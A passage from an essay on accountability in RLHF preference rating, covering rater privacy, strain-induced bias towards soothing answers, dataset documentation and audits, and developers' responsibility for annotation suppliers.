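Díaz and colleagues illustrate the conflict between privacy and withdrawal with a hypothetical project in which people rate how toxic 20,000 tweets are. The project's researchers deliberately keep no link between annotators and their answers. This protects people who may have described their own experience of harassment, but it also means that annotators cannot withdraw their answers later, which the researchers tell them in advance.

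The same example shows that a developer can check for good faith without keeping names. Each batch of 40 questions contains five checks, including an instruction to give a particular response and repeated tweets that should get the same rating. The researchers discard batches that fail two or more checks, which removes 12% of the data. They can do this while the work is under way and then delete the link to annotators' names. But two of the five checks compare annotators' ratings with ones the researchers chose, so they test agreement with the researchers as well as attention.

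Bribery may come to light only months later, so an outside body could keep the list that connects raters' names to their judgments and open it only after a specific accusation. Courts similarly keep jurors' names on file when they conceal them from the public. The developer doesn't need this list to send raters ordinary news. In the example from Díaz and colleagues, annotators can join a mailing list and see which papers have used the dataset.

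### Whether strain is an excuse

Raters may also judge differently when they are exhausted or upset. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who work under sustained distress come to prefer answers that immediately validate a user's feelings and that are slow to suggest practical help. If so, strain would push raters towards answers like A.

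The effect of a few strained raters doesn't average out in a large pool if they all lean the same way. In the paper's example, raters make 20% of judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the soothing answer. With idealised training and a β of 0.1, the model would give that answer about 77% of the time instead of 50%.

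Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the shift, and it might add less information than the developer expects. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and conditions within each group make their judgments slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), their ratings provide only about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

All these values are illustrative. Nobody has measured them among preference raters, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who see worse material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis and describe what would count against it, such as ratings that stay stable over a long session after accounting for topic. Their proposed pilot compares three versions of one publicly available model. It could show whether training made the model more soothing, but not whether tired raters were the cause.

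Rubel and colleagues allow that Hart's captain might lack the capacity for responsibility if she drank because of extreme, clinical anxiety. Even if the hypothesis is true, a rater who leans slightly towards comforting answers after six hours of reading about self-harm is far less impaired than such a captain. She can still tell a good answer from a terrible one, and she has no excuse for clicking at random.

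She has a better excuse for the bias itself, because she probably can't notice it and the kinder answer just seems better to her. The developer or supplier can compare ratings from the start and end of thousands of sessions, limit how much disturbing material each person sees, and pay for breaks. So strain would reduce the rater's responsibility and increase theirs, especially now that someone has warned them about it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that working conditions are a technical matter as well as an ethical one, which gives developers a selfish reason to examine them. Replacing raters with AI wouldn't necessarily help, since a model that already has the bias can pass it on when it judges another model's answers.

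### What documentation and audits reveal

People need to know what a developer did before they can ask it for a good explanation. CrowdWorkSheets, proposed by Díaz and colleagues, is a set of 25 questions for people who build datasets from crowdworkers' judgments. The questions cover the task, the choice of annotators, the platform and pay, the analysis, and the release of the data. A developer answering them has to provide the exact instructions it gave annotators, say whose perspectives it favoured or screened out, and explain whether annotators knew how it would release their work and could withdraw it.

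These questions would have exposed some of the problems in the fatigue case. A reader would have seen the one-line instruction and might have asked why nobody in the pool had medical training. The answers can also reveal contradictions. In the tweet example, the researchers ask for annotators' personal judgment but exclude anyone who doesn't label certain tweets as toxic. That may be a sensible way to keep out people who take part in hateful communities, but the resulting data no longer show what everyone thinks.

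The framework is a limited tool for holding developers to account. It is voluntary, and developers fill it in themselves. None of its 25 questions asks who approved the instructions. It documents a dataset, so it doesn't cover later decisions such as the value of β, which did more than the raters to remove the advice to see a doctor.

An audit can examine the data without relying on the developer's description. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) looked for human values in Anthropic's published preference data. Five researchers listed seven kinds of value and labelled 6,501 examples by hand. On a trial set of 200, their labels agreed closely (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They assigned 37% of the examples to information seeking, 31% to wisdom and knowledge, and only 3% to justice and rights. They trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole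 dataset and two others.

The audit shows less about raters than its title suggests. The classifier assigned 33.84% of the conversations with preferred answers to wisdom and knowledge, and 33.71% of those with rejected answers. For justice and rights, both figures were 1.76%. We would expect the two sets to differ more if the labels captured what raters favoured, so the labels seem mostly to reflect the conversations' topics.

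The method makes this likely, because each pair of conversations in Anthropic's data is usually identical until the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). In longer conversations, it may never have reached the part that raters were comparing. The hand labels have a similar weakness. One example of information seeking is a request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccination, which the model answers by naming a clinic in Binghamton, New York, with no information about where the user lives. The label fits the question but doesn't indicate whether the answer was good.

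Obi and colleagues learned more about raters' choices by reading individual examples. In one, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred reply suggests redefining the word "woman". The rater may have chosen that reply only because the alternative was worse. Even so, a developer that had read the example could have removed it before training.

To find out why raters preferred answer A, an auditor would have to examine cases where two principles conflict and see which one the raters favored. Buyl and colleagues propose ways to measure this. When they applied their measures to Anthropic's data and another safety dataset, they found that annotators had excessive discretion and often used it arbitrarily. They also found that a reward model can learn annotators' priorities closely without the finished language model doing so, which means an audit of the raters can't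 replace an audit of the model.

### What the developer must explain to raters

Laundering can wrong raters as well as the public. A developer that responds to the user's illness by saying "our raters preferred this answer" blames people who can't reply, a third of whom chose the other answer. Raters can object even if they are only contracted workers, just as a waiter can object when the restaurant blames him for the chef's mistake.

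A rater who loses work also has a claim to know why. Rubel and colleagues describe how Houston schools dismissed teachers based partly on scores from a company's secret formula. Teachers couldn't check their scores, and the district wouldn't correct a mistake because it would have had to pay to recalculate every teacher's score. A federal court agreed that this violated the teachers' right to due process. Private clients don't have the same legal duty, but an agreement score that a rater can't see or challenge is unfair for the same reason.

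If raters are constituents, the developer would have to tell them when it overrode their judgments on contested questions, and why. For example, it could tell the whole pool in a short notice that two thirds of them preferred the reassuring answer, the developer's doctors disagreed, and the developer trained the model to recommend a check-up. Under the extension model, the notice would be useful only as feedback on how well raters had guessed what the developer wanted.

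### Developers and their suppliers

A rater can't demand an explanation from a company she can't identify, and the public can't always identify her employer either. Silva reports that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used for their AI models. When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied responsibility as employers and pointed to their suppliers.

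They may be right about employment law. But employment law is only one source of responsibility, and a company can be answerable for conditions it influences even if it didn't sign the contract. A client that sets the price and the deadline largely decides how long a rater can spend on each comparison. The supplier can't excuse itself by blaming the client, since it chose to accept the terms and decided how to divide the money.

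Clients can also impose conditions on suppliers. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends data-labelling suppliers to its customers. Silva writes that Amazon screens these suppliers for cybersecurity and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no sign that the screening covers labour conditions. Amazon replied that its general standards require every supplier to keep workers safe and treat them with respect. It could check whether suppliers meet those standards as part of the same screening.

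The denial is harder to sustain when a developer owns part of the vendor. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google, reportedly worried that Meta would learn about its plans, said it would stop using Scale AI, and other clients left too. A month later, Scale AI said it was cutting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. It told Silva that Meta's investment has no connection to its contributors' pay or the work available to them.

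Google's departure shows that developers have secrets to protect, but a supplier's name reveals much less than the tasks it carries out. In 2005, Nike published a list of the factories that make its shoes and clothes, after years of arguing that the list would help its competitors, and other clothing companies followed. AI developers could do the same, or at least give the names to a regulator. Someone harmed by a model's answer could then find out who rated it and under what conditions, even if the developer preferred not to say.
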